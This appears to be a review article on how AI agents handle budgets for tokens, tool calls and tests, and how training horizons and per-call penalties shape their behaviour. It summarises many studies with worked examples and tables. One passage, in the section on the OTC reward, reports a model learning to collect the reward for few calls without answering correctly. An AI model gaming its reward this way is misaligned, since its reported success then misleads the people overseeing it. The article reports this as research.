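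Liu, Tian and colleagues also estimate how many tasks can be solved at all with a budget of 50, and their figures imply about 82%. With INTENT, GPT-5 nano solved 93% of those tasks. Most of the other benchmarks with budgets don't include an upper limit like this.

BATS did worse than the simple tree search with GPT-5 nano, and used more than twice as many tokens as INTENT with either model. However, its designers built it for web search with separate caps, and a rival team adapted it here to a market with one shared budget. INTENT's simulator and predictor need training on several thousand records of earlier tool use. INTENT also checks only whether the agent's plan fits the budget, so an agent about to answer without enough information would always pass.

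Random prices make the task somewhat artificial, because a cheap tool is as likely to be good as an expensive one. An agent that prefers cheap tools could do well here but badly in a real market, where better data often costs more.

### Unused budgets in newer models

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a larger budget changes what agents buy. A local search costs 18 units, reading a document costs 22, and a "deep research" tool costs 260. In 115 tasks, cheap searches cannot reach the answer, and a route through deep research costs about 322. GPT-5.4 never used deep research with a budget of 202, which was right because it could not afford the whole route. But it used deep research on only one task with a budget of 370, and on three with a budget of 644. In most runs it called no tools.

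Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake on 72 tasks that cheap searches could solve. It used deep research on 1.4% of those tasks with a budget of 90, and on 19.4% with a budget of 480. An agent that spends more when it has more is therefore not necessarily using its budget well, because it also has to judge whether it already has enough evidence. Each agent attempted each task only once at each budget, but the results for GPT-5.4 are too lopsided to be due to chance.

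Stopping before the cap can also be correct. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Flash between 10 and 50 calls to answer questions from a database, told it the budget and warned it when it had used about 80%. Accuracy rose sharply as the cap increased from 10 to 30 calls, then levelled off. On the larger of two question sets, the number of questions cut off by the cap fell from 118 of 258 to 11 over the same range. The agent settled at about 13 turns per question and did not measurably improve with a higher cap, which suggests that it usually stopped because it had finished.

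The amount of budget an agent leaves unused is a poor guide to whether it stopped too early. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) had five open-weight models search the literature before proposing research ideas. With a cap of 10 calls, the models used between 36% and 68% of their budget, and raising the cap from 5 to 10 did not measurably change the quality of their ideas. How much of the budget a model used was unrelated to whether a larger budget helped it.

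Some agents keep searching when they would do better to answer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) compared answering at once with continuing to search from the same point in a run. For Qwen3-8B, answering at once succeeded 14.9% of the time, while continuing used about 2.5 more calls and succeeded 1.3% of the time. Two other small models showed the same pattern. When the agents were reminded of their budget, doubling it from 8 to 16 actions made them call tools more often, so budget reminders can encourage useless searches.

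To pace itself, an agent must also estimate how much work remains. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded agents working without being told of a limit, then replayed each run and asked the same model at every step how many more tokens it would need. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. On every kind of task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On search questions, Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate (75.8%), but the range it predicted contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. The models were also slow to recognise failure. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

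A model can also learn to pace itself through training, as the search agent in *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) did without a counter. Developers can now get a counter as a standard feature for several Claude models, including Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes it as a countdown that covers everything the model reads and writes during a task. The countdown is advisory, so the model may exceed it, and the documentation gives no figures on how well the models follow it.

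Because this budget counts tokens instead of calls, it changes the choice between snippets and whole pages. Under a cap on calls, opening a page uses one call regardless of its length. Liu, Wang and colleagues let their agents read up to 150,000 characters of a page, or roughly 37,000 tokens. That is almost twice the smallest budget Anthropic accepts (20,000 tokens), so an agent on a small token budget may have good reason to rely on snippets.

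## Coding agents that pay for each test

A coding agent can often check its answer by running code, but each run takes time and money. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett therefore reduce the reward for a correct answer with each check the agent makes first. With a discount factor of 0.9, a correct answer is worth 1 with no checks, 0.9 after one and 0.81 after two. A wrong answer is worth nothing however many checks the agent makes, so an agent that is likely to fail loses very little expected reward by checking. With a fixed penalty per check, it would lose as much as an agent that is likely to succeed.

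### Three boxes

In the simplest of their three tasks, one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. On each turn the agent can look inside a box, which multiplies its eventual reward by the discount factor γ, or commit to a box, which ends the game.

The puzzle comes from a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. In his version, every box holds a reward of unknown size and has its own opening cost, and the agent keeps one of the rewards it finds. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) explains that the best policy is to give each box an index and open the boxes from highest index to lowest. The index is the reward the agent would already need to hold for opening the box to break even. For example, a box that costs 1 to open and holds 10 half the time has an index of 8, because an agent already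 holding 8 would have a 50% chance of gaining 2.

Weitzman's agent has to open a box before taking what is inside, and the general problem is much harder without that requirement. According to *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022), simple rankings are then no longer optimal, and the best order for opening two boxes can depend on what the agent found in a third. Ding and colleagues also let their agent take an unopened box, but their puzzle stays easy because exactly one box holds the prize. When the agent finds a box empty, the probabilities for the remaining boxes all rise by the same factor, so their ranking never changes.

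The best policy comes from working backwards. With one box left, the agent knows where the prize is, so committing is worth 1. With two left, committing to the likelier box is worth its probability, while looking inside is worth γ, because either result shows where the prize is. With three left, looking inside the likeliest box, which has probability p, is worth

γ × (p + (1 − p) × V)

where V is the value of the best choice between the other two boxes if the first is empty.

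Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. If the first box is empty, each of the others has a probability of 0.5. Looking again is then worth 0.6 and committing is worth 0.5, so V is 0.6. Looking in the first box is worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48. Committing to the first box without looking is worth 0.5, so the agent should not look.

The paper's main text gives a simpler rule, which is to commit if the best box's probability is greater than γ and otherwise to keep checking. In this example, the rule leads to checking because 0.5 is below 0.6, but committing is better. The rule is always correct when the probability is above γ, because a look is never worth more than γ. But a look is worth the full γ only if it is certain to locate the prize, which is true with two boxes but not with three. With these probabilities, looking first is better than committing only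 if γ is above about 0.618.

The error affects only that sentence and its explanation. The published algorithm, which supplies the reference policy, works backwards to compare the two values at every stage, and it would commit at once in this example. Ding and colleagues therefore compared their model with the correct policy.

### With and without the probabilities

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, played 100 puzzles with discount factors between 0 and 1. Its prompt either included or omitted the probabilities, and it either wrote out its reasoning or acted immediately.

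| Condition | Matched the reference policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 0.649 |
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |

The model needed both the probabilities and the reasoning. In one puzzle the probabilities were 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ was 0.2. Without reasoning, the model looked in the 4% box, then in the 68% box, and then took the third, by which time the prize was worth 0.04. With reasoning, it committed to the most likely box right away, because it calculated that committing was worth 0.68 and looking inside first was worth 0.192.

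The 23% match rate is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems, because the reference policy used probabilities that the model did not have. Without them, on that same puzzle, the model treated the boxes as equally likely, worked out that guessing was better than looking, and guessed the 4% box. Nothing in its prompt could have led it to a better choice. If all discount factors from 0 to 1 are equally common, the best possible agent without the probabilities would earn about 0.50 on average, and the model earned 0.476.

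Some mismatches with the reference policy may also be harmless. For example, when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and γ is 0.7, an agent has an expected reward of 0.63 whether it looks in the first or second box first, but only one of those choices follows the reference policy.

### Guessing a file's format

In the second task, the agent uses code to answer a question about a data file, such as the average of its salary column. The code can read the file properly only with the right three settings: the character that separates the columns (comma, semicolon or tab), the type of quotation mark (single or double), and whether to skip the first row. There are 12 possible combinations. The file's name contains clues. For example, "_eu" makes a semicolon more likely.

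The agent has three kinds of action:

- It can test a setting, which reveals the true value without error. It can run several tests in one turn, but it pays for each.
- It can run code with the settings it thinks are right, and see the output and any error messages.
- It can answer, which ends the task.

A correct answer earns a reward of 1, multiplied by the test discount for each test and by the run discount for each run. Ding and colleagues vary how much a run reduces the reward relative to a test, using ratios of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. At a ratio of 4, one run reduces the reward as much as four tests, and at 0.5, two runs reduce it as much as one test. The prompt includes both discounts and an explanation of how to compare them.

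Since the agent needs at least one run to read the file, its main decision is whether to test first. Suppose the test discount is 0.8 and the agent's best guess at all three settings is right with probability q. If the guess fails, the agent tests everything and runs the code again. Both plans include at least one run, so that cost cancels out, and guessing beats testing everything first if

q + (1 − q) × 0.8³ × (run discount) > 0.8³

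At a ratio of 4, the run discount is 0.41, and guessing is better only if q is above 38%. At a ratio of 0.5, the run discount is 0.89, and a q of 10% is enough. The same filename can therefore justify a guess at the lower ratio and a round of tests at the higher one.

A small separate model, trained on 1,400 files, supplied the probabilities by predicting each setting from the filename. On other files, its predictions were correct 67% of the time on average. Qwen3-8B then attempted 300 new tasks at each of the four ratios, with or without these estimates in its prompt, and with or without reinforcement learning beforehand. The table gives averages over the four ratios.

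| Agent | Tests | Code runs | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with estimates | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with estimates | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

### A trained agent that always tests first

Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. Higher accuracy alone would have raised it to about 0.238, so most of the gain came from making fewer checks.

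But the trained agent never ran code without testing something first, whatever the ratio. It had the information it needed to adapt, since every prompt stated the prices and its training covered a range of ratios. Its averages of 2.13 tests and 1.39 runs would fit a routine of testing two settings, guessing the third, and running the code again if the guess was wrong. That routine does reasonably well across the range of prices, but it wastes tests when runs are cheap and the filename is a good guide.

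Ding and colleagues argue that plain training has to teach the agent both how likely each format is and how to act on that, using a single reward. There may also be a simpler cause, which is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour the agent tries. Once an agent always tests first, it stops finding out how often the filename alone would have been enough.

With the estimates in its prompt, the agent adapted to the penalty for running code. Even before training, it often ran code straight away when the penalty was small, and it tested more as the penalty grew. It kept doing this through training and earned a reward of 0.268, the highest of the four.

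The improvement over plain training is only 0.009, or about 3.5%. Significance tests showed no gain over plain training at the two higher ratios, 2 and 4, so the average advantage must come mainly from the lower ratios. This makes sense, because an agent that always tests first is usually right to do so when a run costs as much as two or four tests. A benchmark that used only those two ratios would not have revealed the problem with the trained agent.

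The estimates also have to be good. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with noisy probabilities or with uniform ones, which treat every option as equally likely, the reward was 0.251, lower than the 0.259 from training without any estimates. The uniform probabilities are a rough control because they add similar text to the prompt but no information about the file. Their low score suggests that the original gain came from the information in the estimates.

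The comparison still favours the agent with estimates in one respect. The small predictor learned from the true format of every training file, while the agent trained with plain reinforcement learning had only rewards and the results of its own tests. The prediction task was also easy. Filenames contained only four possible clues, giving 16 combinations, so a table of past frequencies could have produced much the same estimates.

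### Testing the wrong setting

The agent must decide what to test as well as whether to test. In one example, the agent trained with estimates had to read the file "must_eu.csv". In its prompt, the probability that the separator was a semicolon was about 0.85. The most likely values of the other two settings were much less certain, at 0.589 for the quotation mark and 0.607 for the first row. Each test had a discount of 0.77 and each run a discount of 0.3515, so one run had the same discount as four tests.

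The agent noted that a run cost as much as four tests, so tests were the cheaper way to resolve its doubts. It then tested the separator, which was the setting it was already most sure about, and the quotation mark.

A better plan was to test the other two settings and assume that the separator was a semicolon. The two tests and the first run of the code leave 0.77² × 0.3515 = 0.208 of the reward, and the assumption is right 85% of the time. If it is wrong, the agent can test the separator and run the code again, which brings the expected reward to about 0.186. After the tests the agent chose, its best option was to test the third setting too, for an expected reward of about 0.160, which is about 14% less.

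Ding and colleagues present this run as an example of weighing uncertainty against cost, and the agent mentions both in its reasoning. But in their example from plain training, the agent tests the same two settings. Two runs can't show how common the mistake is, though they show that an agent can discuss prices sensibly and still choose its checks badly.

### Looking up a fact

In the third task, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts and could retrieve a document before answering. Retrieval multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The agent should retrieve if

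γ × (chance of being right with the document) ≥ (chance of being right from memory)

The model was right 57.8% of the time when it always retrieved. A discount of 0.5 makes retrieval worth about 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory whenever its chance of being right is above 29%.

Applying this rule requires an estimate of how reliable the model's memory is. The model's stated confidence was almost useless for this, differing from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. To calibrate it, Ding and colleagues asked the model for its confidence on a separate set of questions, compared the answers with how often it was right, and fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic probability. They required that higher stated confidence never give a lower probability. Calibration reduced the average error to about 3 points.

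| Agent | Retrieved | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Chooses, no reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Chooses, with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Chooses, with reasoning and calibrated probabilities | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

The agent with the highest accuracy received a much lower reward than the two that reasoned about when to retrieve. Calibrated probabilities made the agent's choices follow the rule more closely, but as in the coding task, the reward rose only slightly. The agent with these probabilities retrieved a little more often than the one without them, so the improvement came from choosing better which questions to look up.

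### Stating the limit

Every agent in the file-reading task was told the prices, so the experiment can't show whether stating them made a difference. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, using a cap on tokens. In that study, an agent repaired short Python programs. After each attempt, the agent was told how many hidden tests the program had passed and could try again. The cap allowed roughly two attempts.

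The main experiment used 136 programs, with four runs of each under every condition. One condition served as a placebo by adding a neutral sentence to the prompt, saying that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations. This changed the prompt without giving the agent any information about its budget.

| Cap enforced | Sentence in the prompt | Programs repaired | Tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
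| No | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| No | States a budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| Yes | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Yes | Neutral | 60.7% | 992 |
| Yes | States the budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points, so it clearly constrained the agents. Stating the budget seemed to recover 4.4 of those points, but the neutral sentence recovered 7.2. A countdown after every turn did no better than a neutral message in the same place (58.0% against 58.7%). At a tighter cap of about one attempt, stating the budget did slightly worse than the neutral sentence.

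This is a reason to be cautious about the Budget Tracker for search agents. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared it with an agent that received no extra text, so some of its smaller gains could have come from adding any text. Its largest gain, 18.6 points on programming tasks, is much bigger than the effect of the neutral sentence here.

The result may not carry over to limits on tests. The agent could do little with its knowledge of the budget because it could only write another complete program. Models are also bad at estimating how many tokens they will use but can easily count tests or turns, so Nabi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with a limit on turns. They used a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B for the main results. A second, smaller model repaired too little (11.1% without a cap and nothing with one) to show any effect of the wording.

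### A contest with one pool of credits

USACOArena charges agents for tests as part of a much larger task. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 problems from a programming olympiad and a fixed pool of credits to spend on hints, local tests and the tokens they generated. The designers can also charge for time, but they switched this off when comparing models. Agents earn points for solving problems, and the credits they spend matter only for breaking ties.

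In one contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 points with the standard budget. Halving the budget lowered its score to 8.3, while doubling it had little or no effect, with a score of about 13.0. Because the maximum score is 54, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the best agents are limited by ability rather than budget.

GPT-5-Codex scored up to 29 in individual runs, compared with Gemini's best of 19, but Gemini won about 70% of the time. GPT-5-Codex attempted only the problems it was confident about, while Gemini tried more problems and made more mistakes. The rules favour Gemini's approach because the penalty for a wrong submission counts only toward the tie-break and doesn't reduce the budget for further work. An agent can therefore submit an uncertain solution to find out whether it is right, and it loses little if it is wrong. GPT-5-Codex's caution would make more sense in a contest where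 wrong submissions lost points.

An agent spends credits from one pool on everything, so these results don't show how it responds to the number of credits charged per test. It might run fewer tests to save credits for reasoning, or because it trusts its code. To distinguish these reasons, a benchmark would have to vary only the charge per test, as the file-reading task does with its four ratios.

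### Tests in real software

The file-reading task isolates that choice by leaving out most of what makes testing difficult. Each test answers one question with perfect reliability, and the agent knows the question in advance. The task's results come from one small model working with artificial filenames in episodes of about three and a half turns.

In real projects, a test run can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried and failed eight times to run one set of tests, mostly because it kept repeating a command that could not find the right module. When it used the project's own test script, all 31 tests passed. Another agent ran the same test eight times within nine steps, filtering the output differently each time. If each run cost money, the first agent would have paid for eight runs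 without learning anything about its code, and the second would have paid for most of its runs to see results it could have saved from its first run.

Some test runs also take more time and resources than others. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) points out that a set of tests can take seconds or minutes, that its output fills the model's context, and that it needs a working installation of everything the project depends on. A cap on turns doesn't account for these differences, because it counts reading a file the same as running a full set of tests.

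Agents also differ in how they check their work. In *Done, But Still Working* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-30B issued only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs and checked its fixes with scripts it had written. Qwen3.5-9B ran tests often, but they rarely passed. If each run of the project's tests used up part of an agent's budget, this would affect Qwen3.5-9B heavily and Qwen3-Coder hardly at all, unless running its own scripts did too.

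## Training agents with short horizons or a charge per call

After reinforcement learning, the file-reading agent had a fixed habit of testing first, even when the charges per call made it better to run the code straight away. How developers build the limit into training partly determines whether an agent learns a habit like this or learns to judge when a check is worthwhile.

Developers can add a limit to reinforcement learning in three ways. They can end each attempt at a task after a maximum number of steps, called the horizon. They can let the attempt continue but reduce its reward for each call. Or they can state a budget in the prompt and vary it between attempts, so the agent can learn to behave differently under different budgets.

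### A check that pays off on the sixth step

Suppose an agent can either guess immediately and be right 40% of the time, or carry out a six-step investigation that always finds the answer. A right answer earns a reward of 1. If the horizon during training is five steps, the investigation never finishes and earns 0, while guessing earns 0.4 on average. The agent therefore learns to guess, and it may keep guessing after training, when it has 30 steps.

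If there is no horizon but each step reduces the reward by 0.05, an investigation earns 0.7, so the agent can learn to investigate. It should go back to guessing only if the penalty is more than 0.1 per step.

The two limits also affect useless checks differently. An agent that makes three useless checks before guessing still earns 0.4 on average under the horizon, but only 0.25 under the penalty. A short horizon thus discourages checks whose benefit comes late but allows useless early ones, while a moderate penalty does the reverse.

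The penalty helps only if the agent sometimes completes the investigation during training, because otherwise there is no complete investigation to reinforce. If the agent is as likely to give up as to continue at each of the six steps, it finishes one attempt in 64, and a batch of eight attempts has about a 12% chance of including a complete investigation. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* that this is a general problem, because reinforcement learning for language models mostly refines behaviour they already show. In their programming tasks, the untrained model solved 69% of problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best existing training method they compared reached a success rate of 64%, still below that figure. Having the model write out varied strategies before acting raised the rate to 73%.

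### Web agents with a growing horizon

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how horizon length affects web agents in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, to complete tasks on websites by clicking, typing, scrolling, going back or starting a new web search. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the model to imitate them.

They first compared training horizons of 5, 10 and 20 steps, and gave every agent up to 30 steps in the test. Most tasks take around six steps, so a horizon of five ruled out many successes. The agent trained with that horizon improved quickly, then got worse, and often ended test tasks early with plenty of steps left. The guessing example would lead us to expect this, but the short horizon also produced fewer and shorter successful attempts, so the agent had much less to learn from.

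Another reason the agent with 20 steps learned slowly is that imitating a successful attempt reinforces every action in it, including the useless ones. If the agent opens four irrelevant links before finding the right page, training makes all four clicks more likely. Early in training, this agent came to associate going back and trying random links with success.

Shen and colleagues therefore increased the horizon during training, from 10 steps to 20 and then 30. A slower schedule, which added one step per round, reached only about 20 steps by the end of the ten-round trial. It scored 29.5%, compared with 32.25% for the faster one, a difference of less than two of the 62 test tasks. The main experiments used the faster schedule and two much larger benchmarks, WebVoyager (427 tasks) and the full WebArena (812 tasks).

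| Horizon in training | WebVoyager success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a fixed horizon of 10, the agent took fewer and fewer steps during training, and it backtracked and started new searches less often. With a fixed horizon of 30, its attempts quickly became longer and it wandered, so it did worse on WebVoyager than the untrained model. With the growing horizon, its attempts became shorter at first. Once the horizon reached 30, they lengthened again, and the agent backtracked and searched more while its success rate rose.

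One task asked for the baking temperature of an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. Early in training, the agent kept returning to the first recipe it had found. Later, when a pop-up blocked one recipe and another gave no temperature, it went back to the list and found one that met all the conditions.

Re-checking improved less clearly. Before any training, the agent changed its action about 25% of the time when prompted to reconsider a task it had declared finished, and this prompting raised its success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Yet even the agent trained with the growing horizon could ignore its own check. When a task required a GitHub repository from 2022, it noted that the one it had found dated from 2021 and submitted it anyway.

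The results for individual websites suggest that the agent learned to explore more without reliably learning when exploring helps. On the recipe site, it succeeded on 57.1% of tasks, compared with 25.7% for the agent with a horizon of 10. It did worse than that agent on Amazon (48.3% against 74.1%) and GitHub (45.2% against 70.9%), where it sometimes left the site for an outside search when the site's own filters would have been enough. Each site has only about 33 tasks, so these figures are rough.

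### Choosing the horizon, and what long episodes teach

A long fixed horizon is not always harmful. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that on two other benchmarks, horizons that differed by up to a factor of two gave about the same reward, although the longer ones used more resources. Its method sets the horizon to the number of steps within which 90% of the agent's successful attempts finish, and updates it as the agent changes.

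An agent can also work longer than it did in training. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent with 50 turns, enough to cover the successful attempts at hard tasks in a pilot run, and tested it with up to 100. The extra turns helped most on the hardest tasks and with unfamiliar apps. The horizon of five in the web experiment, by contrast, cut off many attempts that would have succeeded.

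Agents trained with many turns can lose the benefit of that training when they are allowed only a few. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models from before and after training with different caps on turns. The trained models did much better when they had many turns, but their lead shrank under tight caps, and sometimes they did worse than the originals.

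To find out why, Zhu and colleagues used a grid game in which software can calculate the value of every move. From the same position, the trained Qwen3-4B chose a better move than the untrained model only 42.8% of the time. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose a better move 65.7% of the time and finished 51.3% of games, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model. Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, which takes extra turns that a tight cap doesn't allow. In programming tasks, the average quality of individual steps fell during training even though the reward for whole attempts rose.

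### Rewarding correct answers with fewer calls

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, used a penalty instead of a shorter horizon. Their reward, called OTC, multiplies the score for a correct answer by a factor that depends on the number of tool calls. In the version that compares several attempts at the same question, m is the number of calls in an attempt and n is the smallest number that has led to a correct answer so far. The factor is:

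- 1 if m = n = 0
- cos(mπ / (2m + c)) if n = 0 and m is above 0
- sin(mπ / (m + n)) if n is above 0

The constant c sets how quickly the factor falls, and in the search experiments it was four, the maximum number of calls. If the agent has once answered a question correctly from memory, a correct answer earns 0.87 after one search and 0.71 after two. But if no attempt has succeeded without searching, n is 1 and a correct answer after a single search earns the full reward. As in the file-reading task, a wrong answer earns nothing. When the researchers added the two parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, the model learned to collect the reward for making few calls without answering correctly.

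The table compares OTC with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers. PPO and GRPO are training algorithms. OTC's PPO version has no n, so it reduces the reward for every search, including necessary ones. Most questions in Natural Questions need one fact, while HotpotQA questions require combining several.

| Model and algorithm | Natural Questions: accuracy | Searches | HotpotQA: accuracy | Searches |
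|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 40.4% → 44.4% | 1.43 → 1.01 | 31.2% → 36.5% | 1.80 → 1.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 39.9% → 44.4% | 1.70 → 0.99 | 34.1% → 36.6% | 2.11 → 1.01 |

The 7B model trained with PPO made about two-thirds fewer searches with almost no change in accuracy, so most of its earlier searches had been unnecessary. Accuracy fell for the 3B model with PPO and rose in both GRPO comparisons. Part of that rise may come from steadier training, since Wang and colleagues found that their reward delayed the collapse common in GRPO runs.

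In maths tasks where the tool runs code, a 1.5B model made half as many calls, and its accuracy on a contest fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. The contest has 30 problems, so the drop is a single problem. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a penalty that depends on a problem's difficulty, cites a 14.2% drop under OTC, which matches this result in relative terms.

The averages close to 1.0 suggest that some agents may have learned to search once, whatever the question. There is some evidence against this for the 7B model trained with GRPO. On five sets of questions outside its training, its average ranged from 0.43 searches on trivia questions to 1.22 on questions that need several facts. But these averages don't show whether it skipped searches on the questions it could answer from memory.

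### Paying per search and learning to decline

In *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with the same reward and found that it searched exactly once on every Natural Questions item, including those it could have answered without searching.

The reward partly explains this. If every attempt at a question searches once, n is 1 and every correct attempt earns the full reward, so the agent has no incentive to answer from memory. *CARE-PO* (2026) criticises OTC for taking its reference count from the agent's own attempts, which makes the standard for efficiency change with the agent's habits.

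Gul and colleagues made two changes. First, before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on 1,000 example attempts per dataset, each with a randomly chosen number of searches from zero to two. The examples contained no information about what the model knew, and about 35% of the answers were wrong, so they mainly served to get the model to try different numbers of searches. Second, they made the penalty for searching stricter by giving no reward to an attempt that searched if another attempt at the same question succeeded without searching.

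| Training | Natural Questions: no search | One search | HotpotQA: no search | One search | Two or more | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC | 0% | 100% | 19.5% | 80.2% | 0.3% | 44.8% |
| Warm start and OTC | 0.2% | 99.8% | 23.5% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 55.4% |
| Warm start and strict charge | 36.4% | 63.5% | 28.9% | 34.7% | 36.4% | 53.3% |

With the strict charge, the agent correctly answered 57.4% of the Natural Questions items for which it chose not to search. A model trained without a search tool correctly answered 26.0% of all the items. If the agent had skipped searches at random, its accuracy on the skipped items would have been close to 26.0%. It had therefore learned which questions it could answer without searching.

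The HotpotQA results resemble the six-step example on a smaller scale. Many of these questions need two searches, and the first may be of little use without the second. Under the same charge, the agent without a warm start almost never searched twice, while the one that had seen two-search attempts did so on about a third of questions and was over ten points more accurate. Harsher charges made the problem worse. On another multi-step dataset, an agent without a warm start stopped searching and scored 9.7%, compared with 44.3% for one with a warm start and the same charge. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns about strong penalties early in training.

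When an agent is trained with a charge per search, its attempts to search also indicate which questions it can't answer from memory. Gul and colleagues tested this by removing the search tool and counting any attempt to search as declining to answer. On Natural Questions, the agent trained with the strict charge declined 85.4% of the questions that the original model always got wrong and about 19% of those it always got right. A method that trains the model specifically to decline reached 84.5% and about 13%, but it requires first measuring which questions the model can answer. The agent trained with OTC alone tried to search on every question, so it counted as declining all of them.

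The charge did not stop agents from asking for help on every question when the help was perfect. When the researchers replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer, every agent learned to ask every time within 50 training steps. Asking always led to a correct answer, while answering from memory often failed, so agents settled on always asking before they learned which questions they could answer without help.

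Charging for searches also doesn't solve the problem of unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but made models 12.8% worse at declining unanswerable ones. An agent that declines by asking for a search has recognised only that its memory is insufficient, and hasn't established whether a search would help.

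### Settling too early

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, studied agents that repeatedly choose among five options with unknown average payoffs. The agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so each choice both checks an option and commits a turn to it. Trying a neglected option could reveal a better one, but it gives up a turn with the current favourite.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on games of 50 choices and tested them on games of 300. One version learned from the payoffs. Another earned a reward for matching the choices of upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard algorithm that gives each option a score:

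average payoff so far + C × √(ln t / N)

Here t is the number of choices made so far, N is the number of times the agent has tried this option, and C is a constant set to 0.5. The algorithm always picks the option with the highest score.

| Player | Average payoff | Chose the best option | Abandoned the best option by choice 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 7B model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
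| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Always picks the highest average | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The agent trained to match UCB had a slightly higher average payoff than UCB itself, but in five of 64 games (7.8%) it never chose the best option again after the 50th choice. The untrained model never did this, though the exact rate for the trained agent is uncertain with so few games.

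The cause is probably the formula in the agent's written reasoning, which used ln(N + 1) in place of ln t in 98% of cases. For an option tried twice, the UCB bonus rises from 0.70 at the 50th choice to 0.84 at the 300th, so the algorithm eventually tries it again. With the agent's formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the agent tries the option again, so two unlucky results can keep the agent from ever trying it again.

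The reward made this mistake easy to learn. UCB picked the option with the highest average in 83% of its first 50 choices, so an agent could match it most of the time without learning when to explore. The agent learned to check less, which usually worked. Short training games may have contributed, because a second look at a neglected option can improve fewer later choices in a game of 50 than in a game of 300, but Chen and colleagues did not vary the length of training games.

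### Training on many budgets

By 2026, several teams were varying the budget during training. Zhu and colleagues varied the cap on turns, which improved success across budgets and made the quality of individual steps decline less.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained Qwen3.5 models to complete requests in simulated apps. At every turn, the prompt stated the total and remaining budget in tokens, calls or steps. They compared eleven training objectives, including one that stopped each attempt when the budget ran out and several that let it continue with a penalty. The agent can still learn how to solve the task from an attempt that runs over budget, which matters most when successes within budget are rare.

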